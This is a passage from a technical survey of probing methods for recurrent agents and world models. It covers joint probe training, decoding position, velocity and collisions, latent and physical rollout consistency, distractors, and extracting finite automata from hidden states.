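The stability results fit this explanation. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% of runs with λ = 64 reached epoch 500 without diverging, compared with 10% of runs without the probes. With 128 units, the figures were 30% and 7.5%. But a baseline that diverges in 90% of runs probably wasn't well tuned, and a lower learning rate or gradient clipping might have brought some of the same benefit without labels. Zahorodnii compares λ = 64 only with λ = 0 in these tests. A run with shuffled labels would have helped show whether the content of the labels mattered.

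As expected, the supervised variables became easier to decode. Features of the game that were never in the loss also became easier to decode, but their scores beat those from an untrained network only when λ was 64. Zahorodnii suggests that the probes may have led the network to learn a more complete model of the game. For features that describe the pipes, the improvement could also come from a correlation. A skilled player steers towards the gap, so the bird's height and the gap's height rise and fall together, and a hidden state that records the bird's height more accurately makes the gap's height easier to estimate. This comparison used four networks per setting.

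Zahorodnii also cut the networks off from their observations partway through an episode and let them run on their own predictions, as in an imagined rollout. Networks trained with the probes drifted away from the true course of the game more slowly if the cut came at step 10 or step 60, when the bird was between pipes. They had no advantage if it came at around step 35, when the bird was passing through the first pair. Zahorodnii guesses that the game is much less predictable at those moments, which are also when an agent that relied on the model would most need accurate predictions.

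These results come from one simple game and one network design. The experiments leave out rewards, so they don't show whether an agent would fly better with the improved model. The right λ depends on the scale of both losses, so the value 64 won't carry over to other projects. Zahorodnii proposes reducing λ to zero after the early part of training, when the probes seem to help most, but did not test this.

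Results from *Informed POMDP* (2023) suggest that the benefit depends on the task. The paper introduced Informed Dreamer, a version of the recurrent Dreamer agent that learns to predict extra information available only during training. Informed Dreamer often learned faster than Dreamer and ended with better policies, but in some environments it performed worse.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) found that state labels helped more when the agent learned less about the state from reward alone. A GRU agent chose about half of the symbols that moved a hidden counter through a cycle of k states. It had to bring the counter to an accepting state, and received a reward only at the end. Allchin measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state. With k = 3, this margin for an agent trained on reward alone was 99% of the margin for an agent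 also trained to predict the true state, and the state labels added 0.03 to a reward score on which 1 is optimal. With k = 11, the margin from reward alone was only 31% of the margin with labels, and the labels added 0.43 to the score.

### The evidence that joint training gives up

If a probe decodes velocity from a frozen network that was trained only to predict observations, then, with suitable controls, this is evidence that the prediction task led the network to store velocity. If the probe and network were trained together, the same result shows only that the training made velocity decodable, because the velocity labels were also used to train the network.

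Allchin's experiment makes use of this by treating the jointly trained agent as a benchmark. Its probe score indicates how much of the state a network of this kind can learn to encode, while the score of an identical agent trained without the labels indicates how much the agent learns from the reward alone. Anyone who trains a probe jointly and also wants to know what a network learns from the task alone should train a second network with λ = 0 and probe that one.

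Joint training also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable. If we add the two-unit position memory to any recurrent network, with no connections from the two units to the rest, a linear probe on the combined hidden state reads velocity perfectly. Every prediction and action stays the same, and so does L_pred. Gradient descent is unlikely to separate the units this completely, but the joint loss doesn't rule it out, and a large hidden state has plenty of room for numbers that affect only the probe.

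Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a non-recurrent image network. The input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. They attached a linear classifier for each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer and trained the classifiers jointly with the network. Then they copied one quarter's activations from one image into the network's run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the copied digit required. On test images with digits in positions excluded from the training set, 20.5% of these swaps gave the right answer, compared with 20.6% without the classifiers, so the joint training had made no difference to how the network used the digits.

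They got better results on an LSTM that turns written commands into moves on a grid. Joint training raised the share of correct swaps from 44% to 68% for commands with new colour combinations, and from 36% to 46% for new sizes. The share stayed at or near zero for new directions and longer routes.

The trained-in variable affected behaviour in Allchin's agents. Across seven jointly trained agents, editing the hidden state along the direction that encodes the counter's state switched the agent's preferred action to the one the rules implied in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. This makes sense because an agent can't steer the counter well without keeping track of it, so the agent can earn more reward by using the copy that the labels have already put in its hidden state. It has no such incentive to use a labelled variable that is irrelevant to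 the task.

The jointly trained head's own score is also a poor measure of success, since the network and the head have adapted to each other. Dingeto reports scores only from fresh probes, fitted after training. In one experiment, the heads had to predict whether each of 512 mostly rare words was present. They reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", but a fresh probe could decode nothing. Once Dingeto weighted the loss so that rare and common answers counted equally, fresh probes could separate "present" from "absent" almost perfectly. A head for rare events in control, such as near-collisions, could fail in the same way.

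### A decoder that never sees the intermediate states

In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder with the network but withheld labels for the intermediate states they wanted to decode. Successful decoding is therefore stronger evidence about what the network represents than it would be if the decoder had been trained on those labels. They used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which fixed rules determine the next grid from the current one. An encoder turned the first grid into a hidden state, a recurrent network updated it several times, and a decoder predicted a later grid from the final hidden state. The training loss covered only that later grid, plus an autoencoder loss for reconstructing the first grid directly from the encoder's output. After training, they applied the decoder to the hidden states in between.

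If the network works out the game one step at a time and stores each grid in the format the decoder has learned, the decoder should output the intermediate grids, and it mostly did. Wichers and colleagues counted a decoded grid as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate grid. A score of 1 means that the decoded grids matched every intermediate grid. Networks with three updates for three steps of the game averaged 0.99, and those with four averaged 0.93.

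The loss did not include any intermediate grid, so these matches are evidence about how the network solved the task. The order of learning also supports this. In networks trained to predict the fourth grid, the decoded third grid reached 98% accuracy about 2,800 training steps before the fourth did, and the second about 5,500 steps before.

The method depends heavily on a common format. Without the autoencoder loss the score fell to 0.56, and when each update had its own weights, so that the network was no longer recurrent, it fell to 0.40. When the formats didn't match, Wichers and colleagues could sometimes fix this by training the decoder further to produce grids that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones. For networks with two updates for three steps of the game, this raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71. But a decoder trained to produce realistic grids may produce one whether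 or not the hidden state contains it. In the Game of Life, researchers can check for this by comparing the decoder's output with the true grids, but nobody has a record of the positions that a chess network might be considering.

The approach did not work on a larger network trained on chess, possibly because that network represents future positions in a format the decoder hasn't learned. It is also of little use for reading a single number, such as speed, from a network whose inputs and outputs are LIDAR readings, because the decoder produces only what the network was trained to output.

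### Supervising the quantities that decide success

Because joint training shapes the hidden state, researchers must decide which variables to include. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, choose these variables based on the task's success criterion. In their block-stacking task, for example, a trial succeeds if the robot's hand ends within 2 centimetres of its goal and the blocks within 4. Their world model, LeWM, uses a transformer rather than a recurrent network. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent vector z_t, and the transformer predicts the next one, ẑ_t, from the recent vectors and actions. To plan, the system compares many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal image's vector.

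That distance can only pick out successful sequences if the vectors encode the hand's position finely enough. In the original model they don't seem to: a linear probe's median error for the hand was about 3.2 centimetres. Hara and Suzuki therefore add a term for each quantity p in the criterion,

(λ/d) · [ mean ‖W z_t − p_t‖² + mean ‖W ẑ_t − p_t‖² ]

where d is the number of coordinates of p. The same linear head W reads both the encoded and the predicted vectors, because the planner compares one kind with the other. They discard the head after training. When they supervised the hand alone, the probe's error fell to 0.14 centimetres.

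Success rates changed much less. Supervising every quantity in the criterion raised success from 30.1% to about 35% at stacking, from 91.5% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, and from 68.5% to about 72% at carrying a cube. Success on a coffee-machine task improved only with supervision of the coffee pod without the hand. Supervising quantities outside the criterion, such as the hand's position in the cube task, made no significant difference. The exact figures are not very reliable, because each comparison used one trained model per condition, and gains across five stacking models with different seeds and weights ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 percentage points.

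Partial supervision could do harm. When Hara and Suzuki supervised only the hand in the stacking task, success rose by 6 points on trials where the hand just had to reach its goal, but fell by 8 points on trials where it also had to move a block. The median error for the block at the bottom of the stack, which the hand never touches, grew from 0.96 to 3.49 centimetres. Zahorodnii's unsupervised features became easier to decode, but this one became harder, so supervising one variable can evidently degrade the network's representation of another.

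More accurate probe readings didn't guarantee better planning. With the large pretrained video encoder V-JEPA 2 kept frozen, supervising the hand's position roughly halved the error in predicting it, from 1.18 to 0.58 centimetres, but the planning success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither of two changes to the planner's distance measure restored the original rate.

*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also started from LeWM, found that training the model to output the scene's physical state made objects' positions easier to decode but hardly improved prediction or control. It worked much better to encode the physical states as a second stream during training and have one predictor forecast both streams from either one, which raised average success from 53.6% to 78.2%.

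This seems to conflict with Zahorodnii's result, where simple state labels did improve prediction, but two differences between the set-ups could explain it. Wen and colleagues' labels leave out velocity, so a single image already shows much of what they contain, whereas Zahorodnii's include velocity, which the LSTM has to infer from memory. The prediction targets also differ. LeWM's encoder learns together with its predictor and can drift towards vectors that are easy to predict. Zahorodnii froze the autoencoder beforehand, so the LSTM could lower its loss only by predicting the game better.

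## What probes have recovered from recurrent agents and world models

Recurrent networks trained to maximize reward or to predict their next observation learn to encode a good deal about their surroundings. Researchers have used probes to recover an agent's position in a maze, its collisions, the rough floor plan of a house, the velocity of a swinging pole and, in Sokoban, the moves an agent is about to make. Probes usually decode position accurately and velocity less accurately. But a probe's score is a poor predictor of how well the agent performs. In one maze, the recurrent agent whose position was easiest to decode navigated worst.

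### Position in a maze

That maze was one of five in which Mirowski and colleagues probed their agents. The designs included an agent with no memory, one with a single LSTM, and one with two LSTMs, one feeding the other. The two-LSTM agent also received its velocity, last action and last reward as inputs, and learned to predict depth from the top LSTM. For the best agent of each design, the table shows how often a linear probe picked the right cell of the maze, with the agent's average score in parentheses.

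| Maze | No memory | One LSTM | Two LSTMs, depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3% (84) | 88.6% (110) | 95.4% (122) |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6% (111) | 80.4% (155) | 94.0% (202) |
| Small, new goal each episode | 51.8% (64) | 51.1% (66) | 85.5% (91) |
| Large, new goal each episode | 30.0% (77) | 33.4% (51) | 72.4% (109) |
| I-shaped, new goal each episode | 42.2% (102) | 87.8% (203) | 62.3% (269) |

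In the first four mazes, the agent with the most decodable position also had the highest score, and Mirowski and colleagues consider decodability and score to be correlated. This pattern did not hold in the I-shaped maze, where another agent with two LSTMs, which learned to detect when it had returned to an earlier location, also had a higher score than the single-LSTM agent (252 against 203) even though its position was less decodable (68.5% against 87.8%). Once it had found the goal, it got back there in 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 for the single-LSTM agent.

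The likely reason is the maze's symmetry. The goal is at the end of one of four arms, and the route to any arm has the same sequence of turns as the route to the diagonally opposite one. An agent can therefore treat the two routes alike without performing worse. Mirowski and colleagues plotted the LSTM cell states with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The single-LSTM agent's cell states formed four clusters, one for each goal location. The cell states of the agent with 68.5% accuracy formed two main clusters, each covering a pair of opposite arms. If this explanation is right, many of the probe's errors should confuse a maze cell with its counterpart in the opposite arm, a pattern that accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

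The probe also read only the top LSTM, so a low score is weak evidence about the whole agent. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that the lower LSTM supplies the information about which goal is current, and it may have held some of the missing position information too.

The column for agents without memory shows that much of a high position score can come from the current image. In the small maze with a fixed goal, the probe on the agent without memory was right 64.3% of the time, compared with about 2% for blind guessing, because a single view often identifies a place in a maze that never changes. Changes in the probe's output over time are better evidence of memory. When the game moved an agent to a new random location, the probe's probabilities spread over many cells, then narrowed to nearly one as the agent looked around.

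### Maps and collisions in a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained an LSTM agent without vision to rule out the current image. The agent had to reach a given point in a simulated copy of a real house that it had never entered. At each step it received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It still stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of episodes.

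This agent has no collision sensor, so it can detect a collision only when it tries to move forward 25 centimetres and barely moves. Decoding collisions is therefore more informative than decoding its current position, which is one of its inputs. A linear probe on the hidden state and cell state predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. Random guessing would score 50%, though always giving the more common answer could score higher. Wijmans and colleagues then refitted the probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights out of 3,072. Those ten units gave 96% accuracy.

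Because this probe is linear, its success means the network must have done at least part of the collision calculation itself. A network that stored only the agent's last two positions would contain enough information to detect a collision, but a linear probe could not extract it, because the agent can move in any direction and the length of a movement is not a weighted sum of coordinates.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a larger decoding network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The plan marked which areas were free to walk in, and covered only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by intersection over union,

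IoU = (area free in both plans) / (area free in at least one plan)

and found an average of 32.5%. With the memory of an untrained LSTM that they had moved along the same paths, the average was 12.5%.

The decoder supplies some of the detail. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because it had learned that houses have corridors. The decoder in the untrained comparison could learn the same regularities, so the extra 20 points must come from what the trained agent stores. It is less clear whether the agent stores anything like a map, because a record of its path and collisions might be enough for a decoder that has learned what houses look like.

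Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the memory is useful for navigation. Wijmans and colleagues took the memory of an agent that had reached its goal, gave it to a second blind agent at the original starting point, and trained the second agent to make the same trip. They measured path efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failed trips counted as zero. The first agent averaged 62.9% and the second 85.0%, 13 points more than an agent trained the same way but starting with an empty memory. The first agent's memory helped just as much on the return trip. The memory therefore contains spatial information that another LSTM can learn to use, though the experiment doesn't show that the first agent used it in the same way.

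The memory is also selective. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's positions from up to 256 steps earlier, and the decoders were less accurate on detours, where the agent looped away and came back. This would make sense if the network keeps what helps it reach the goal. An operator using such a decoder to trace a robot's path might not see its detours.

The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps when they tried to decode floor plans from agents with a depth camera. They conjecture that vision makes the task easy enough to solve without a map. An agent that can see the walls needs to remember less about them, so a variable that one agent must store may be missing from the memory of an agent with better sensors.

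### Velocity from images

A recurrent agent usually has to infer velocity too, unless a sensor measures it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared how well probes recover position and velocity from the recurrent world model DreamerV3 and two non-recurrent ones, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They trained each model on pendulum, cart-and-pole and two-jointed-arm tasks, using either camera images or the simulator's true state, with four training runs for each combination. They report each multilayer probe's error as a percentage of the shuffled-label control's error, so 100% means the probe did no better than the control.

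Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions and differed little between models trained on images and models trained on the true state. Velocity errors were between 3% and 22%, and the models trained on images did consistently worse. On the cart-and-pole task, their median velocity errors were roughly 2 to 15 times larger than those of the models trained on the true state. The errors were largest at high speeds, where an operator would most want a reliable reading.

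A model that receives the true state is given the velocity and only has to retain it, while a model that receives images has to infer velocity from changes in position, which magnifies small errors. Images on the cart-and-pole task are 0.02 seconds apart. If a model locates the cart to within a millimetre in each of two successive images, its estimate of the change in position can be off by up to 2 millimetres, and its estimate of the velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second. Using more images averages out some of this error but makes the estimate lag when the velocity changes.

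The two non-recurrent models normally receive the last three images together. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained them on one image at a time, their velocity error rose to about 130%. The error can exceed 100% because a probe with no real signal to use can still fit noise in its training data, which makes it less accurate than a probe that always predicts a value close to the average.

They also trained new cart-and-pole models that received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. This reduced the probe's velocity error to between 1% and 2% for both non-recurrent models, whether they received one image or three. For DreamerV3, the error fell only from 9.5% to 8.1%, so a variable can be in a network's input and still be hard to decode from its latent state.

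### What the state contains and where the model takes it

A world model has to predict how its latent state will change, and a probe on states encoded from real observations doesn't test this. In the earlier two-unit network, an agent moving at a steady 0.3 metres per second can give a hidden state of (1.00, 0.97). Suppose a world model uses this hidden state but predicts the next position by adding half of the last change instead of all of it. As long as real positions keep arriving, a probe reads 0.3 metres per second without error. If the observations stop, the model predicts 1.015, then 1.0225, and never gets past 1.03, although the agent reaches 1.30 after one second.

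Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure this second kind of failure with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. Let m_t be the latent state that the model computes from the real observations up to step t. In an RSSM this is the pair (h_t, z_t). Let F be the learned transition, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The test starts from the first latent state of an episode and applies F repeatedly to the recorded actions:

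m̂_0 = m_0, m̂_{t+1} = F(m̂_t, a_t)

It then compares the predicted latent state after H steps with the one that the model computes from the real observations:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ_e ‖m_{e,H} − m̂_{e,H}‖² / Σ_e ‖m_{e,H} − m̄_H‖²

Here e runs over the test episodes and m̄_H is the average latent state at step H. This is R² again, applied to the whole latent vector. A perfect model scores 1 at every horizon, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. Because DreamerV3 draws part of its latent state at random, its prediction is the average of 500 rollouts.

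LRC needs no labels, but a model could have a high LRC while encoding almost nothing about the world if it discarded most of what it observed and kept only a few things that are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore use LRC together with probes. They call a world model faithful if its predicted latent states match the ones it computes from real observations and no two different world states share a latent state.

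The test may be unfair to recurrent models because each rollout starts from the first observation of an episode. A DreamerV3 model trained on images has therefore seen only one frame and can't infer velocity from earlier ones. This matters less because the episodes start near rest, but starting the rollouts later would probably have better tested what the model's memory adds.

#### A simulation with perfect decoding

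To show how decoding and prediction can give different results, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider simulated the cart-and-pole task without a learned model. A planner tried random action sequences in a copy of the true simulator and carried out the first action of the best one. They then corrupted the planner's information in three ways.

First, they gave the planner the true state but added noise to the simulator's transitions. Decoding was perfect because the representation was the state itself, but the reward and LRC both fell as the noise increased.

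The second version passed the state through a fixed, invertible nonlinear function, so no information was lost, and added the same noise to the transitions. The linear probe did badly even with zero noise, when the planner's model was exact. The multilayer probe stayed at an R² of 1 throughout. LRC followed the reward, but neither probe's score did.

The third version kept the transitions exact but added noise to the encoding. LRC collapsed because small errors at the start grew over the rollout, while decoding stayed high. The reward could also stay high, because a planner that gets a new observation after every action can tolerate errors in its later predictions. Neither a low LRC nor a high probe score is therefore enough to establish how good control will be.

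#### The trained models

The trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 models could also earn high rewards from images even though their rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test on episodes produced by each model's own controller, LRC was the same or lower in every case but one. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC after 30 steps were uncorrelated across tasks (rank correlation of −0.11).

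One explanation is that an agent doesn't depend only on its world model. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and action networks and planned with only the learned transition model, using a probe to score how close each predicted state was to the goal. With models trained on the true state, this planner earned about 900 points on the two swing-up tasks, roughly as many as the complete agent. With models trained on images, it earned only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart and pole, because the removed networks had been making up for inaccurate predictions.

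The velocity experiment measures how much of the prediction error comes from missing velocity information. The table gives the results on the cart-and-pole task. Each cell lists the probe's velocity error, followed by LRC after ten steps. The two non-recurrent models received three images at a time.

| Model | Images | Images and true velocity | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.5%, 63.8% | 8.1%, 37.9% | 2.3%, 95.2% |
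| TD-MPC2 | 11.5%, 29.6% | 1.9%, 80.8% | 1.2%, 97.4% |
| LeWM | 10.2%, 96.7% | 1.3%, 99.6% | 0.7%, 100.0% |

For TD-MPC2, better velocity readings came with much better predictions. LeWM's ten-step predictions were already good and improved slightly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say the extra input had no effect on DreamerV3, but its LRC fell by 26 points and its reward also fell. They suggest that the true velocity creates a mismatch inside the RSSM. The velocity is available when the model computes z_t from an observation, but not when it predicts ẑ_t from h_t alone, and the rollouts depend on that prediction.

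With images alone (first column), the three models had similar velocity errors, between 9.5% and 11.5%, but their LRC ranged from 29.6% to 96.7%, so the probe results could not be used to tell which model predicted best.

Accurate prediction over ten steps wasn't enough for control either. Adding the true velocity raised LeWM's reward from images only from 151 to 178, while the version trained on the true state reached 757. The rollouts were tested over 30 steps, which cover less than a second, and swinging the pole up takes longer than that.

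Missing velocity is also only part of the problem. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the full true state, including velocities, after passing it through up to three layers of a fixed, approximately invertible network. The inputs still contained all the information, but both LRC and reward fell as they added layers, and LeWM solved the task only with one layer or none. With two layers, LeWM failed the task even though a probe's position error was still under about 2% of the control's, which would look excellent in most probing papers.

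*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports a case in which a high probe score did not reveal a planning failure. In three training runs of LeWM on a simple two-room task, a position probe reached an R² of 0.99 on ordinary images, but planning did worse than random actions. Planning failed because of a set of test images that looked almost identical to the real environment but were far from anything in the training data.

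### Reading imagined rollouts

Probes can also help to check predictions, by translating an imagined rollout into named variables. The usual procedure is to fit a probe on latent states computed from real observations, freeze it, and apply it to the states that the model predicts. If g is the probe and s_H the true world state after the same actions, the accuracy of the decoded rollout is

PRC(H) = R²(s_H, g(m̂_H))

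Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call this physical rollout consistency. It measures every model on the same scale, using positions and velocities, whereas LRC uses each model's own latent vector. The two measures agreed fairly well across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

A probe can misread an imagined state for two reasons. The model may have predicted the wrong future, or the predicted state may be too unlike the probe's training data for the probe to read it correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out this second risk at longer horizons. Fitting a new probe on imagined states, with labels from a simulator that replays the same actions, can help separate the two causes. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the state still encodes the variable, but in a different format.

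Zhang and colleagues probed imagined rollouts to find out what a world model loses over time. They trained DreamerV3 and STARWM, their modified version of it, in their own environment, where actions change a figure's colour, shape and size. They then fitted multilayer probes and compared accuracy on encoded states with accuracy after 15 steps of imagination.

DreamerV3 kept the figure's colour almost perfectly, with probe accuracy at 99.9% before and 99.7% after. Accuracy for size fell from 98.9% to 87.5%, with a wide spread between training runs. Accuracy for shape fell from 69.4% to 29.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In STARWM, accuracy for all three stayed above 99%.

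The unfamiliar look of imagined states probably doesn't explain the probes' failure on its own, since it should have hurt the colour readings too. The rules of the environment better explain the loss of shape. Colour and size each depend only on their own previous value and the action. Shape changes only when the figure grows past its largest size or shrinks past its smallest, so the model must also track size to predict shape far ahead, and an error in size can cause an error in shape.

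#### Plausible but wrong

An imagined rollout can also go wrong while every state decoded from it looks normal. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks, including running and hopping, with five runs per task. It added a decoder for the body's physical state and trained it jointly with the model, so the decoder's accuracy is weak evidence of what an RSSM would encode without it. Adding the decoder barely changed the agents' performance.

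Each model generated an imagined rollout of 50 steps, with its own controller choosing the actions. The same actions were then replayed in the real simulator, and the body positions decoded from the imagined rollout were compared with the simulator's. The gap grew steadily over the rollout. Five separate networks were also trained to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement was used as a warning signal. In rollouts that started from familiar states, the disagreement stayed low even as the position error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, although the decoded positions were still wrong.

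Berger and colleagues attribute this to what they call attractor behaviour, in which the RSSM's predictions drift towards regions of latent space that are common in the training data. The five networks agree in these regions because all five were trained on many examples from them. The evidence for the drift is qualitative, from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, but it fits the disagreement measurements well. For comparison, they plotted rollouts from a model that predicts the physical state directly. When this model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high, so the failure was visible.

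If they are right, a probe on an RSSM rollout may decode the imagined state correctly and still mislead. Because the imagined state looks like the states the probe was trained on, the probe may correctly decode a body in the middle of a good stride when the real body, after the same actions, has fallen over. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, presumably because a trained agent's data contain mostly successful behaviour and the rollouts drift towards it. Both the positions and the rewards were much more accurate when the latent states were updated with real observations. Anyone who monitors a planner through decoded rollouts should therefore compare some of them with what actually happens after the same actions.

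### Distractors

World models that reconstruct images also encode things that don't matter to the task. The reconstruction loss sums errors over pixels, so an object that covers ten times as many pixels can contribute ten times as much to the loss, whether or not it matters to the task. In the environment of Zhang and colleagues, a figure covers between about 1% and 21% of the image. Its position changes at random and so is useless for prediction, but a probe recovered it from DreamerV3's encoded states with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for always guessing the centre. A probe on the same states got the figure's shape wrong almost a third of the time.

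STARWM addresses this by dividing the image before it reaches the RSSM. An attention module selects the regions that help predict the action taken and that stay similar from one frame to the next. Only those regions enter the recurrent model, and a separate network reconstructs the rest. The error in decoding the figure's position from STARWM was 0.066, close to what guessing would give. When Zhang and colleagues made the figure move predictably, STARWM retained the figure's position through 15 imagined steps, so the model could still represent location.

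Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, added distractors to six robot tasks. In five of them, they added two grey boxes that were larger than the objects the robot had to handle and wobbled without affecting anything. In the sixth, which involves pushing a T-shaped block, they painted a moving dot and a sliding bar onto the image. They then fitted linear probes for the positions of the distractors and for task variables, such as the positions of the gripper and the object.

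The table gives the R² for Dreamer's latent state.

| Task | Task variables | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Lifting a cube | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Moving a can | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Fitting a square nut | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Hanging a tool | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Handing over an object | 0.80 | 0.00 |

On the lifting task, distractors were much easier to decode from Dreamer than task variables. On the other five tasks, task variables were easier to decode, with average scores of 0.68 against 0.19 for distractors. It isn't clear why lifting was different. Hegde and colleagues used only linear probes, so the low distractor scores on the other tasks don't prove that the information was absent.

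Results from two non-recurrent models in the same comparison suggest that the training objective matters more than recurrence. One model predicted future images in a compressed form that a separate network had learned by reconstruction, and its average R² was 0.78 for task variables and 0.73 for distractors. The other, Hegde and colleagues' own model, learned to predict its latent vectors and the robot's actions without reconstructing images. Its average R² was 0.80 for task variables and 0.00 for distractors.

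Models that encoded distractors more clearly did not always perform worse at control. The reconstruction-based non-recurrent model encoded distractors most clearly but performed only slightly worse than a policy trained without a world model, while Dreamer performed very poorly despite encoding far less about them.

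## Turning activations and probe outputs into discrete labels

A speed probe outputs a continuous number, but some variables are binary, such as whether an alarm is on, and a rule such as "Stop if a person is close" requires a yes or no. A threshold is the cut-off that turns a continuous value into a discrete label. Researchers apply thresholds either to the hidden units, which requires no labelled data, or to the output of a supervised probe. Discretizing the hidden state can give a compact description of everything the network stores, but thresholding a probe's output is usually better for a single named variable.

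### Cutting up the hidden state

The simplest method compares every hidden unit with the same cut-off. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), which becomes (1, 0, 0) with a cut-off of 0.5. All hidden states with the same binary code form one cell.

A cut-off of 0.5 suits their networks, whose units range from 0 to 1. Hidden units in an LSTM or GRU usually range from −1 to 1, so zero is more natural there. *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) tested such cut-offs on image classifiers, which are not recurrent. When hyperbolic-tangent units were cut at zero and pictures of fruit were classified from the binary codes alone, the results matched the network's own classifications 94% to 98% of the time. For four larger networks with ReLU units, which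 are never negative, agreement was between 0% and 55% on a harder set of images.

Binarising can also discard the variable of interest. In the two-unit network that stores the current and previous positions, the hidden state (1.00, 0.97) means a velocity of 0.3 metres per second and (1.00, 1.03) means −0.3, but a cut-off of 0.5 turns both into (1, 1). Bins 1 centimetre wide would determine the velocity to within 0.1 metres per second, but a 10-metre track would then need 1,000 bins per unit, or up to a million cells. A linear probe can find the direction of travel with a single cut, x_t − x_{t-1} > 0, because it can cut diagonally across the two units.

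Dividing the activation of each of n units into k bins gives kⁿ possible cells. Ten binary units give 1,024 cells, and fifty give more than 10¹⁵. A recording of 100,000 steps can visit at most 100,000 cells, so with fifty units almost every step may fall in its own cell. A table of such cells would only restate the recording without explaining it.

K-means clustering avoids the grid by placing K centres among the recorded hidden states and assigning each state to the nearest one. This gives K cells however many units the network has. The drawback is that k-means groups states by overall distance. In the two-unit network, it would group them by position, which varies far more than the change in position does.

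### From cells to a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. For example, a light with a push-button has two states, on and off, and stays in its current state until someone presses the button, which switches it to the other.

To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, Wang and colleagues run the network on many sequences, cluster the hidden states, and count the transitions between clusters for each input symbol. For each cluster and symbol, they keep the most frequent transition. They then minimise the automaton by merging states that behave identically on all future inputs.

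Two histories belong to the same group if every possible continuation leads to the same answer after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can do a yes-or-no task on sequences exactly when the number of groups is finite. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses this theorem as a foundation. The light has two groups, histories with an even number of presses and histories with an odd number. For an agent that must find its way back along an endless line, every distance from the start is a separate group, so a finite automaton can only approximate the agent's memory.

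If K is too small, hidden states that behave differently share a cluster, and the automaton appears to choose its next state at random even though the network is deterministic. Kolen argued in 1994 that this could happen with any partition, because tiny differences between hidden states can grow exponentially over time. Wang and colleagues tested this objection on the seven Tomita grammars, standard tasks in which a network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s obeys a rule such as "no three 0s in a row". For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states and tried every K from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the extractions gave a perfectly accurate automaton, with a range of 50% to 100% across grammars, and small values of K accounted for many of the failures. These results answer Kolen's objection well for small tasks with discrete inputs, but they provide little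 evidence about robots. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) addresses the apparent randomness by splitting any cluster whose transitions contradict each other.

An agent that plays from images has no short list of input symbols, so Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made both the memory and the observations of trained agents discrete. They trained one autoencoder to compress the hidden state into B units that can each take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and another to do the same for the image features. They inserted both into the agent so that it ran on the discrete codes. If its performance dropped, they trained it further to match the original agent's action probabilities. The memory has 3ᴮ possible codes, or 81 for B = 4, though an agent may never reach some of them, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous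 Systems* (2023) points out.

After minimisation, an agent that played Pong perfectly had only 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations. Koul and colleagues also found games in which the agent made no meaningful use of its memory, and others in which it acted largely without using the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions. The agent plays using the discrete codes, so its score directly tests whether they preserve the information it needs to play. But minimisation keeps only the distinctions that affect the agent's actions, so it removes any variable that the hidden state encodes but the agent doesn't use, even though a probe could have read it.

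*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a type of automaton that can handle infinitely many input symbols, which is another way to deal with continuous inputs.

### Refining the cells with queries

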